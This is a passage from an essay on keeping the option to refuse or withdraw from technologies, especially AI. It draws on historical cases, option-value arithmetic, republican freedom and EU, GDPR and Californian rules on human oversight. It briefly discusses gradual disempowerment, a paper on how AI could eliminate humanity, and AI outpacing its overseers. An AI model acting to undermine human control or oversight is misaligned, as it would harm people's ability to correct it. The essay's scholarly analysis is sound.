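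Kuilman proposes open standards, which make it easier to replace a provider. Someone who dislikes her email provider can move to another and still write to everyone she knows, whereas someone who leaves a messaging app may lose her contacts. Open standards don't help anyone who wants to give up email itself, so Kuilman also proposes limiting how widely a technology can spread, for instance by capping a platform's number of users.

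In Arthur's model, a cap could work by stopping either technology from getting more than 20 users ahead. It would also reduce the value users get. The two-hundredth user of a single shared technology gets a value of about 28 or 30, depending on her taste, but only about 20 if earlier users have split evenly. Kuilman concedes that we want some things on a large scale, that the right limit is hard to find, and that some harms don't show up until a technology is widespread. A cap seems most useful where the alternative consists of people and skills. A health ministry might let only half of a region's hospitals use a triage program, so that the others would still have nurses who could teach triage.

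Kuilman would also hold designers responsible for a technology's effects for a fixed period, similar to a copyright term. This might make designers more careful about what they release, but it would not restore a skill that everyone has lost.

### Gradual dependence on AI

A whole society might come to depend on AI much as the hospital depends on its program. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over its own future this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments need people's work. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to listen to the people who earn them, and it would have much less reason if it were funded by taxes on the profits of AI instead.

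They expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI decide. Firms and workers will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, before it has done so. If students think hospitals will soon use programs for triage, fewer will train as triage nurses, and the shortage will force hospitals to buy the programs. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might grow richer throughout, which would make their loss of influence harder to notice.

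*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that each decision to rely on AI makes it slightly harder to act without it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first lose out to teams of people and AI assistants, so dependence could grow while humans still appear to be doing the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that any organisation could end up in a predicament like the hospital's. So could a government that wanted to restrain advanced AI. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over, which is roughly what the hospital's board neglected.

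Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which dependence reinforces itself but hardly any in which it provokes resistance. Jedlička thinks a smooth transition to dependence is unlikely, given how people have responded to technology in the past. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike over AI. The European Union, China and the United States also have such different institutions that they may not all reach the same outcome.

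The objection is strong against anyone who treats the outcome as certain. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that the share of American income that goes to workers has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so machines have not yet made people economically unnecessary. But when they consider why people wouldn't simply coordinate to stop the process, they argue that the institutions people would use to resist are under the same pressure. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects workers and companies that depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. People may well resist, but by then they may no longer be able to do without the technology.

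### Who has refused before?

The geographer Thomas Dekeyser says in a University of Minnesota Press podcast that most new technologies have met with pockets of refusal, from machine-breakers in ancient Greece to groups that bombed computer companies in France in the 1980s. He thinks refusal has become harder. The Luddites objected to a particular set of machines, whereas computers are now part of almost everything people do.

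The Luddites were also at a disadvantage because factory owners decided which machines to use. When the Luddites attacked the machines, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Groups that have refused a technology more successfully have usually had some authority over its use.

### The Amish and the telephone

The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in the United States and Canada known for driving horses and buggies, accept some technologies and refuse others. Each church district, typically a few dozen families, has its own rules about what members may use. Ministers have a lot of influence over the rules, but baptised men and women reaffirm them together, usually twice a year. Before deciding whether to allow a device, a district considers what it would do to the community and sometimes lets a few members try it.

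The Amish have limited some technologies instead of giving them up altogether. In the early twentieth century, Amish church leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, forbade telephones in the home, fearing that people would visit one another less. They later accepted telephones in small sheds shared by several families, so people could call a doctor but wouldn't spend the evening chatting. Similarly, many Amish communities let members ride in cars but not own them.

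This makes their farm work slower and closes many careers to them. The dispute about telephones also contributed to a split in the Lancaster church around 1910. Friends and relatives may shun a baptised member who persistently breaks the rules, so the community's ability to refuse a device is different from each member's freedom to decide for herself.

Still, the arrangement has lasted for more than a century. There are now about 400,000 Amish, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. The rules do change, and some communities have allowed mobile phones and computers in their businesses.

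Shared religion clearly helps the Amish, but so does their daily use of the alternatives. A district full of horses keeps harness-makers and blacksmiths in business, so a young family can choose a buggy without having to learn a lost craft. In Arthur's terms, the Amish have enough users to keep the minority technology attractive. They also rely on a wider society that has not refused these technologies. They hire neighbours to drive them, which a whole country that gave up cars could not do, and they go to modern hospitals. The Supreme Court also allowed them, in 1972, to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

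### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents. When colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, he put off the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The pause was voluntary and covered only part of the field, but researchers seem to have respected it. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories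 or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the fears faded.

The scientists gave up little more than some months of work. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public grants, and no patient or company yet depended on the results. But by 1982, people with diabetes could buy insulin made by altered bacteria, so a pause on the whole technology would have interrupted the supply of a medicine.

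Scientists made the decision largely among themselves, and some people objected to this. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents reviewed it and recommended that it go ahead under extra conditions.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to forgo mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.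 The scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work.

Researchers thought it would take at least another decade to make a mirror cell, so little has been lost by stopping so far. Individual mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make these without a living mirror cell. Deciding where research should stop is harder, because some of the parts needed for a mirror cell would also be useful for making large mirror molecules, and banning those parts would mean giving up more.

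The warning is an unusual response to Collingridge's dilemma. The scientists behind it can't demonstrate the harm without running the experiment they want to prevent, and they may be wrong. But refusal is the easier mistake to correct, because scientists can lift a restriction if new evidence is reassuring, whereas they probably could not recall a bacterium that had spread around the world. It is too early to say whether the restraint will last. It depends on scientists and funders in many countries, and a single laboratory could end it.

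### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government restricted gunmaking to a few licensed workshops and warriors went back to the sword. Perrin thought this proved that a country could turn away from an advanced weapon, and he hoped people would remember it in the age of nuclear arms.

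Historians including David Howell have since shown that many guns remained in Japan's villages, where farmers used them to hunt and to frighten wild boar away from their crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. The shoguns controlled who could make and own guns, largely to prevent rebellion, but they didn't abolish them. Armies also had less use for guns because the country was at peace for more than two centuries.

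Japan mostly restricted guns rather than giving them up. The controls lasted a long time because the shoguns had firm authority at home and few enemies who could reach them by sea. They put Japan at little disadvantage until 1853, when American warships with far better weapons arrived to demand that Japan open its ports.

### Why the famous cases can mislead

People who write about refusing technologies tend to pick the same few examples because something memorable happened in each. These examples can't show how often refusal succeeds. Finding that out would require listing every technology that people proposed to refuse at a given time, before anyone knew the outcomes, and following each one.

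The bias could make successful refusals look either more or less common than they are. Stories like Perrin's survive because they are surprising, while most failed campaigns are forgotten. But some of the most complete successes may also leave no record, such as when a laboratory quietly abandons a dangerous idea, or a town turns down a machine and never thinks about it again.

It is also hard to tell what caused the successes. Biologists paused their experiments and states banned blinding lasers when hardly anyone depended on either. Acting early may have helped, or these technologies may have been easier to do without, and the same people would have failed to stop something more profitable however early they had tried. The Amish are the only group discussed here that has kept refusing things its neighbours find indispensable, and this makes every working day harder for them.

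## Should governance protect the option to refuse?

The Amish give something up every working day to keep their ability to refuse technology, whether or not they are right about any particular machine. Similarly, a hospital that kept ten extra nurses in case it wanted to drop its triage program would have to pay them every year, though it may never need them. Whether a government should require or subsidise keeping such an option depends on what people gain from having it, even if they never use it.

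### What is it worth to be able to stop?

Suppose a company wants to build on wild land that nobody could restore. If people will know more about the land's value in ten years, they have a reason to leave it alone for now, since they can still build on it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, included this reason when weighing costs and benefits, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Economists now use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

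Adopting a technology that people can't later drop is like building on wild land. For example, a system might yield a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, it has a 0.7 probability of yielding another 10 and a 0.3 probability of going wrong and causing a loss of 40. Just before the second period starts, people learn which it will be.

| Course of action | Total if nothing goes wrong (0.7) | Total if it goes wrong (0.3) | Expected value |
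|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Adopt, and withdraw on bad news | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Adopt, with a withdrawal that works half the time | 20 | −10 on average | 11 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Being able to withdraw raises the value of the system from 5 to 17, so the option is worth 12, even though there is a 70% chance that nobody will use it. The 12 is the 0.3 chance of trouble multiplied by the loss of 40 that withdrawal prevents. If withdrawal would work only half the time, perhaps because too few of the former nurses would come back, the option is worth 6.

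In this example, the option to withdraw is worth at most 12. People who know they could not withdraw might wait, if the news will reach them anyway. Waiting is worth 7, so for them the ability to withdraw adds only 10.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula. If A and B are the second-period values of two courses of action, the option to choose between them later is worth

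E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they learn the values and then choose. The second is what they can expect if they have to choose now, knowing only the averages. For people who wait, A is the value of using the system (10 or −40) and B is the value of doing without it (0). The first term is then 7 and the second is 0, so the option is worth 7. It can never be worth less than nothing, because someone who chooses later can always do what she would have chosen today. Nor does it depend on any dislike of risk. But the formula leaves out what it costs to keep the choice open.

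The option is worthless if people will learn nothing new, or if they can't act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the idea to companies trying out AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that not every decision made in stages involves a real option. To have one, a company needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on what it can lose, and a meaningful choice at that point. A hospital board may have the right to switch off its program at any time, but with two nurses for 200 patients, it has little meaningful choice.

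Estimates of option value are scarce and vary widely. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests. Uncertainty justified more conservation in that study, but it mattered considerably less than questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up an Iowa lake, 158 people valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over three quarters of what they would pay for the cleanup. Neither case involves a technology like AI, so they mainly show that one can't assume the value is large or small.

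Even a large option value doesn't by itself give a government a reason to act, because a hospital that would gain 12 from being able to withdraw should be willing to pay for that ability itself. But it may not pay if the people who decide don't bear the loss. For example, the supplier and the hospital's managers might share the savings from the program while patients bear most of the risk. Hospitals also draw on the same pool of nurses, so each one that stops hiring makes it a little harder for the others to withdraw, and no hospital has much reason to take this into account.

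### Depending on someone's goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives people a reason to protect even an option they are sure they will never want, which option value does not. Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors the person does not want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them whenever he liked. Even if he never does, people go through only because he lets them. Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody has this kind of power over them, and he calls this "freedom as non-domination".

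Options people don't want still matter to their freedom. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Similarly, patients who grew up with a program's rankings don't become freer by losing interest in being assessed by a nurse.

Philosophers in the republican tradition often use the example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that if freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave would become freer by getting better at pleasing his master. Republicans want to reduce the master's domination, either by curbing his power or by making others less dependent on him. An option to refuse makes people less dependent.

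A supplier that runs a hospital's triage program could raise the price, change how the program ranks elderly patients, or discontinue it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's earlier definition of domination to algorithms and the companies behind them. Under that definition, someone dominates another person if they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other person is in a position to make. The supplier can interfere. Whether it can do so with impunity depends on its contract and the law, but also on whether the hospital could stop using the program.

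Governments can dominate people in this way too. *From access and transparency to refusal* (James, Hynes and colleagues, 2023) describes Robo-debt, an automated scheme the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments. Former claimants could object but could not refuse, because the scheme took their money even while they were appealing, and even when nobody had proved the debt or calculated it lawfully.

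Pettit's account also applies to Fischer's case of Jones, the voter with a chip in his brain. Even if Jones is responsible for his vote, Black, who planted the chip, had control over him the whole time, so on Pettit's view Jones was not free. Because Pettit distinguishes social freedom from free will, someone can agree that responsibility doesn't require alternatives and still want people to have them.

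Hamilton discusses an argument by the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram that automation could make people freer, because a program has no will of its own and, unlike an official, doesn't get hungry or dislike anyone. Patients might prefer it to a bad-tempered nurse for this reason. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that people must be able to challenge the program's decisions, because otherwise it may transmit the will of its creators.

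Refusal is also only one defence against domination. Hardly anyone can do without the water company, but a regulator can limit what it charges. Regulation of this kind works as long as overseers can monitor, contest and override what the powerful party does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of central banks, which are independent partly because legislators can still change their mandate. It also argues that this defence would be strained if an AI system far outperformed its overseers, because the domination would then come from the gap in ability, which no redesign of the institution would remove. The case for protecting refusal is therefore strongest where other ways of holding a system's operators to account are weak. That case also depends on there being an operator. If the hospital ran its own copy of a program that nobody outside could alter,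 it might be just as unable to stop using the program, but no supplier would dominate it.

### Consent without an alternative

People may also want an alternative so that their agreement means something. Olsaretti (2008) argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. What counts as acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, not on her tastes. Olsaretti thinks choices must be voluntary in this sense before we can hold people responsible for the burdens that result.

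The word "because" is important. A patient who would have chosen the program over a nurse accepts it voluntarily even if no nurse is available, much as Locke's man stays willingly in a locked room. A patient who signs the form because nobody will see her otherwise is not accepting it voluntarily. The hospital can't tell them apart by their signatures. If it offers an alternative that both could reasonably take, and few patients take it, the board learns that most are content with the program.

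The objective standard also prevents patients from demanding too much. Waiting an extra 20 minutes for a nurse may be acceptable for a patient with a sprained ankle but not for one with chest pain, regardless of how strongly either feels about computers.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* treats a right to refuse AI as meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. A respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked whether patients could still refuse AI if it routinely read the scans and humans had lost the skill.

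Refusing a technology can create extra work that somebody has to do, even when the skill to do it still exists. *Regulating the drafting fiction* examines official guidance on AI scribes, programs that write up a patient's consultation, and finds that consent remains weak partly because the guidance doesn't fully assign this work. If the doctor has to type up the notes herself, she has a reason to discourage refusal, and a considerate patient has a reason not to refuse. Some guidance requires only notice, so a clinic can put up a poster in the waiting room telling patients about the program without giving them a choice about its use.

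### Would protecting refusal delay the benefits?

The most obvious argument against protecting refusal is that people will lose the benefits of the technologies they refuse or put off. In the worked example, waiting loses the 10 that the system would have yielded in the first period. If the system detects heart attacks early, people may die because of the delay. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

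Gans's main argument is that delay may not teach people anything. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone did with the land. But some harms from AI may become known only when people use it, in which case those who wait will know no more than before.

Suppose instead that a harmful system in the worked example causes a loss of 40 from the first period on, and that people can find out whether it is harmful only by using it. The first period is then worth −5 on average. People who can withdraw should still try the system, because they can expect to gain 7 in the second period, for a total of 2. People who can't withdraw should stay away, because they can expect to lose 5 in each period. Gans similarly finds that the case for fast adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible.

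This is a good reply both to people who think that protecting refusal means delay and to people who want to use delay to protect it. It works less well in Collingridge's dilemma, when the harm shows only after people have lost the ability to withdraw. A hospital might learn within weeks that its program underestimates pain in children, and switch it off. But it might need ten years to learn that doctors trained without triage nurses make worse decisions, and by then the nurses would be gone.

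In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion than Gans, partly because society learns about the risks over time in their model. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They assume that nobody can scale a technology back down, and that the company in charge may know more about it than the regulator but care less about harm to others. The regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if she ran it herself, and forbids the company to go faster. She raises the limit after good news and holds it after bad news. The company may go slower. If it decides to hold back even though it cares less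 about the harm than society does, society generally benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that in their model no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company has privately learned.

A regulator could apply this to triage by letting a tenth of a region's hospitals use the program at first, then a quarter, and so on. Patients elsewhere would have to wait for its benefits, which is a serious loss if the program is good. That loss should therefore outweigh the case for delay when a hospital can easily stop using the program, or when the likely harm is small compared with the lives saved, but not when adoption is hard to undo and people can learn a good deal from a few hospitals.

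### Who pays for the spare nurses?

Protecting an alternative can take resources even if nobody refuses the technology. For example, ten nurses kept as backup who mostly wait for a program to fail could be treating patients elsewhere. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* accepts that patients have a strong claim to refuse language models that threaten privacy, human oversight or equitable care, but considers the claim weaker when the institution would have to maintain parallel staff or systems.

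In the worked example, full protection is worth 12, so option value justifies spending up to 12 on it, but not 15. A cheaper, less reliable alternative may still be worth having. Suppose a complete reserve of nurses costs 9, and a smaller one that would cope half the time costs 2. The complete reserve leaves a gain of 3 (12 − 9) and the smaller one a gain of 4 (6 − 2), so the smaller one is better.

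Several hospitals could also share a reserve of nurses, as long as they don't all need it at once. But if they all use the same program, one fault could stop triage in every hospital at the same time. A region that wants to save money by sharing spare nurses therefore has a reason to use more than one program.

Cost is a decisive reason not to keep a full alternative to everything. It is harder to use cost to answer objections based on consent and domination, because we don't usually decide whether someone may be subject to another's will by comparing prices. Still, a health service with a fixed budget can't give every patient an alternative to every machine, and patients who refuse a program for trivial reasons have a weak claim on money that could treat somebody else.

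### When one group refuses for everyone

In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced plans to turn a dockside area of Toronto into a "smart" district with digital devices throughout its public spaces. About 30 residents began a campaign against the project, and the campaign grew to include more than 1,000 people and many organisations. The company withdrew in May 2020. James and colleagues regard this as a successful collective refusal, although the company blamed the pandemic's effect on business. If the campaign did force the withdrawal, a small fraction of the city's nearly three million people made the decision for everyone else, including some who might have wanted to live in the district.

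But the project would also have imposed a choice on people. Someone who objects to sensors in a street can't avoid them while walking down it. When a technology is part of a shared space, some people decide for others whether to accept or refuse it, so it matters who has the authority to decide and whether everyone affected has a say. An elected council that refuses has a better claim to speak for the city than a company or a campaign does.

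This defence doesn't work when people could have refused separately. If a hospital can let patients who dislike its program see a nurse instead, their dislike is a poor reason to deprive everyone else of the program. But even one patient's refusal can affect others. A hospital with two nurses may need both to check doubtful rankings, and each patient who insists on seeing a nurse leaves a few rankings unchecked. The hospital may then reasonably make that patient wait, or refuse the request on a busy night.

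### Is it only a preference for the familiar?

People often prefer an existing arrangement just because they are used to it. A rule that requires new technologies to be justified, but not old ones, could build this bias into law. Patients also die under the old way of doing triage, when a tired nurse overlooks a heart attack.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have either more or less of something should explain why the present amount is best. For example, someone who opposes replacing any more of a hospital's nurses with a program should be able to say whether the hospital ought to hire more nurses and, if not, why not. There may be a good answer, such as that the hospital has just enough nurses to cope if the program breaks down.

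Refusing a technology can also close off choices. The OECD chapter notes that delaying spending on climate change to learn more may let irreversible warming continue. A region that bans triage programs for 20 years may end up with no engineers who understand them. The charge of bias is therefore fair when a policy counts only the irreversible effects of adoption.

This objection has less force against protecting an option to refuse. Ten years after the hospital buys the program, it will be the familiar arrangement, and the staff may defend it simply because they have never known anything else. If people have kept an alternative in working order, they can compare the two directly.

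### "Somebody else will do it anyway"

Refusal may seem futile if competitors carry on, because a company that gives up a profitable system can lose customers to a rival that keeps it. In the worked example, suppose withdrawing after bad news costs the company 15 because its rivals do not withdraw. Withdrawal then saves 25 instead of 40, and the option is worth 7.5 instead of 12. If withdrawing would cost more than 40, the option is worth nothing to the company.

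Whether refusing a technology is futile depends on whether others can still cause the same harm. If a hospital stops using a dangerous program, its own patients are safer, whatever other hospitals do. If one company stops selling software for forging voices and its customers simply buy from another, the victims gain nothing. The argument that refusal is futile is strong when customers can switch sellers like this, unless a rule can bind all the sellers. A common rule also helps a company that would like to refuse, because its rivals must give up the same sales. Such a rule is hardest to obtain among rival states, which have no government above them.

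People who profit from a technology have a reason to call it inevitable. If others believe them and stop funding alternatives, the prediction may come true. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), an opinion piece, criticizes journalists for repeating such claims from companies and calls for more attention to who makes the decisions. This is a reason to ask for evidence that refusal is futile, but it doesn't show that refusal would work.

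### A liberty, an alternative or a duty

The weakest protection is a liberty, which means nobody may punish a person or group for refusing. It requires little, and it is often enough when an alternative already exists. A patient who doesn't want an AI scribe needs little more than this if her doctor still takes notes by hand. A hospital board gains almost nothing from the liberty to drop its program if it has no nurses to take over the work.

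A funded alternative requires somebody to provide another way of doing the task and somebody to pay for it. For AI scribes, this might mean paying for the extra time a doctor needs to write notes herself. For triage, a health ministry might pay for enough nurses to see patients who have a serious reason to avoid the program. The argument from consent calls for this form, which suits services people can't do without. The alternative must not depend on the same supplier if it is also to protect the hospital from domination.

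The third form is a duty on those who sell or adopt a system to keep it reversible. A law could forbid contracts that a hospital can't leave, and require the supplier to hand over records in a form that other programs can read. The hospital would have to keep enough trained staff and show that it could withdraw within, say, a month. It could practise by having nurses sort the patients for one day a year while the program runs in the background, so that a doctor can step in if the two disagree about someone who may be in danger. The exercise would also give the board some idea of how likely a withdrawal is to succeed. A limit on the speed of adoption serves the same purpose for a whole region, much like the cap on adoption that Kuilman proposes.

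This duty makes the most sense where a failure could do great harm, people are likely to learn more, and those who adopt the system would not bear most of the loss. It need not be permanent. If ten years of use reduced the chance of trouble in the worked example from 0.3 to 0.02, a reliable way to withdraw would be worth only 0.8, and a government could reasonably stop requiring one that cost more. But it would learn very little from ten years without an accident about what the supplier might charge once the last nurses had retired.

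## Who can refuse AI today, and what does refusing achieve?

The European Union's AI Act makes refusal part of an overseer's job. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, credit scoring and programs that sort emergency patients. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware that she may rely on it too much, and override its output. She must also be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system", and to halt it with a stop button or similar control.

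### Stopping a system and doing without it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets overseers decide not to use a system "in any particular situation", which seems to cover single cases, such as one patient's triage ranking, rather than a decision to give up the program altogether. The article also requires that a system be able to halt "in a safe state". A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but a hospital that depends on a triage program is in trouble as soon as the program stops. The Act requires hospitals to give overseers training, authority and support, but not to keep enough nurses to work without the program.

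The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either can refuse. But the law can exempt the police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. It is also unclear how anyone will check that overseers can do what Article 14 describes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop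 button, but only an experiment could show whether anyone would press it. Anthropic's testers mostly approved a dangerous command, which suggests that overseers may not.

### Refusing for everyone

The EU legislature refused certain uses of AI on everyone's behalf in Article 5 of the AI Act, so people don't have to decide case by case. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job recruitment, so applicants don't need to know that such software exists or risk annoying an employer by objecting to it.

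Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, describes how the ban on emotion recognition came about. The first draft of the EU AI Act required little more than telling people about the software. Campaigners replied that the software had almost no scientific basis, because people don't all show the same feeling with the same expression. If they are right, fairer training data or a better explanation of the results would not help, since the software would still measure the wrong thing. Sharma calls such systems "Impossible AI" and warns critics against exaggerating their powers, since critics who say the software can read minds are accepting its sellers' main claim.

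The final ban was narrower than the campaigners wanted. It doesn't stop border guards from using emotion recognition on travellers, although a traveller is even less able to refuse than a job applicant. Sharma also notes that the Act doesn't forbid software that predicts where crimes will happen.

Two more European bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, covering AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Under the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company may not sell an image generator that is intended for such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The law does not ban other image generators.

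A ban also needs somebody to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the original bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. The lack of cases could mean that companies dropped the forbidden uses or that nobody looked very hard.

### A ban or a right to object?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly serious way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

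Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right to object. A ban would require a bank to meet one of the exceptions before letting a program reject anybody, whereas a right to object would let the bank automate every decision until somebody complained. The difference matters most to people who have never heard of Article 22, because only a ban would protect them.

*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) reports that European data protection authorities already read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in December 2023, in a case about a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. According to a legal summary, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the court held that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle" and that producing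 a score counts as an automated decision if the bank's action depends decisively on it. SCHUFA therefore couldn't avoid Article 22 just because the bank made the final decision.

This could help April, the applicant whom Herbert rejected on the advice of a biased program. Herbert had the final say, so the decision was not obviously automated. But if he always follows the program, April could argue that his decision depends decisively on its ranking. If he weighs each case himself, Article 22 does not help her, even though the program may still have influenced him.

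In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a larger package of changes to digital law. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition. The EU's data protection authorities also asked legislators to keep the prohibition in principle (Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, 2026).

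An early compromise draft among the member states left out the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February. Parliament and the member states then have to negotiate, and the court's reading stands until they finish.

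### California's opt-out

California's privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 that give people the right to opt out of automated technology in significant decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education or health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is no evidence yet of how the opt-out works in practice.

The rules apply only when technology wholly or substantially replaces human judgement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who signs whatever list the software produces would not meet this standard.

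But a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, since most people who get what they want won't appeal, whereas an opt-out requires the business to find a human before anyone knows the result. An appeal can correct a bad decision, but it doesn't let an applicant stop the software from evaluating her, and she has to suspect a mistake before she can complain. The rules also exempt some hiring software from the opt-out if it works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate, so April might have no right to refuse a program like Herbert's if its supplier removed the bias.

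### Should patients be able to refuse?

Neither law gives patients a general right to refuse AI in medicine, because a doctor who consults a program usually still makes the decision. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have a broader right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three kinds of reason.

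One argument for being able to refuse medical AI is that doctors help patients work out what they want. A patient with cancer may not know whether she would accept severe side effects for a few more months of life until she has talked about it with someone. If a program has already ranked the treatments, the ranking depends on some assumption about what she would accept. This is a good reason to be able to refuse a program that plans treatment. It is a weaker reason to refuse one that only looks for a fracture on an X-ray, because that doesn't affect the conversation.

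Ploug and Holm also point to bias and opacity. A patient may have no way of knowing whether a program works well for people like her. Doctors can be biased and hard to understand too, so this argument depends on how well the program and the doctor have each performed. If good tests show that the program is more accurate for patients of her age and background, she would be refusing the safer option. We let competent adults refuse the safer option in surgery and drugs, and it is hard to see why diagnosis should be different.

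Their remaining reason is that patients can have rational concerns about AI's effects on society. For example, a patient might fear that doctors will lose the ability to read scans. Refusing AI for her own scan won't prevent that, and a health ministry could do far more, but she may still reasonably not want to take part.

All three arguments support her right to refuse the program. None of them by itself obliges a hospital to provide a human who can do the job equally well, because the right patients generally have to refuse any treatment doesn't entitle them to whichever one they want.

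### What happens when people opt out?

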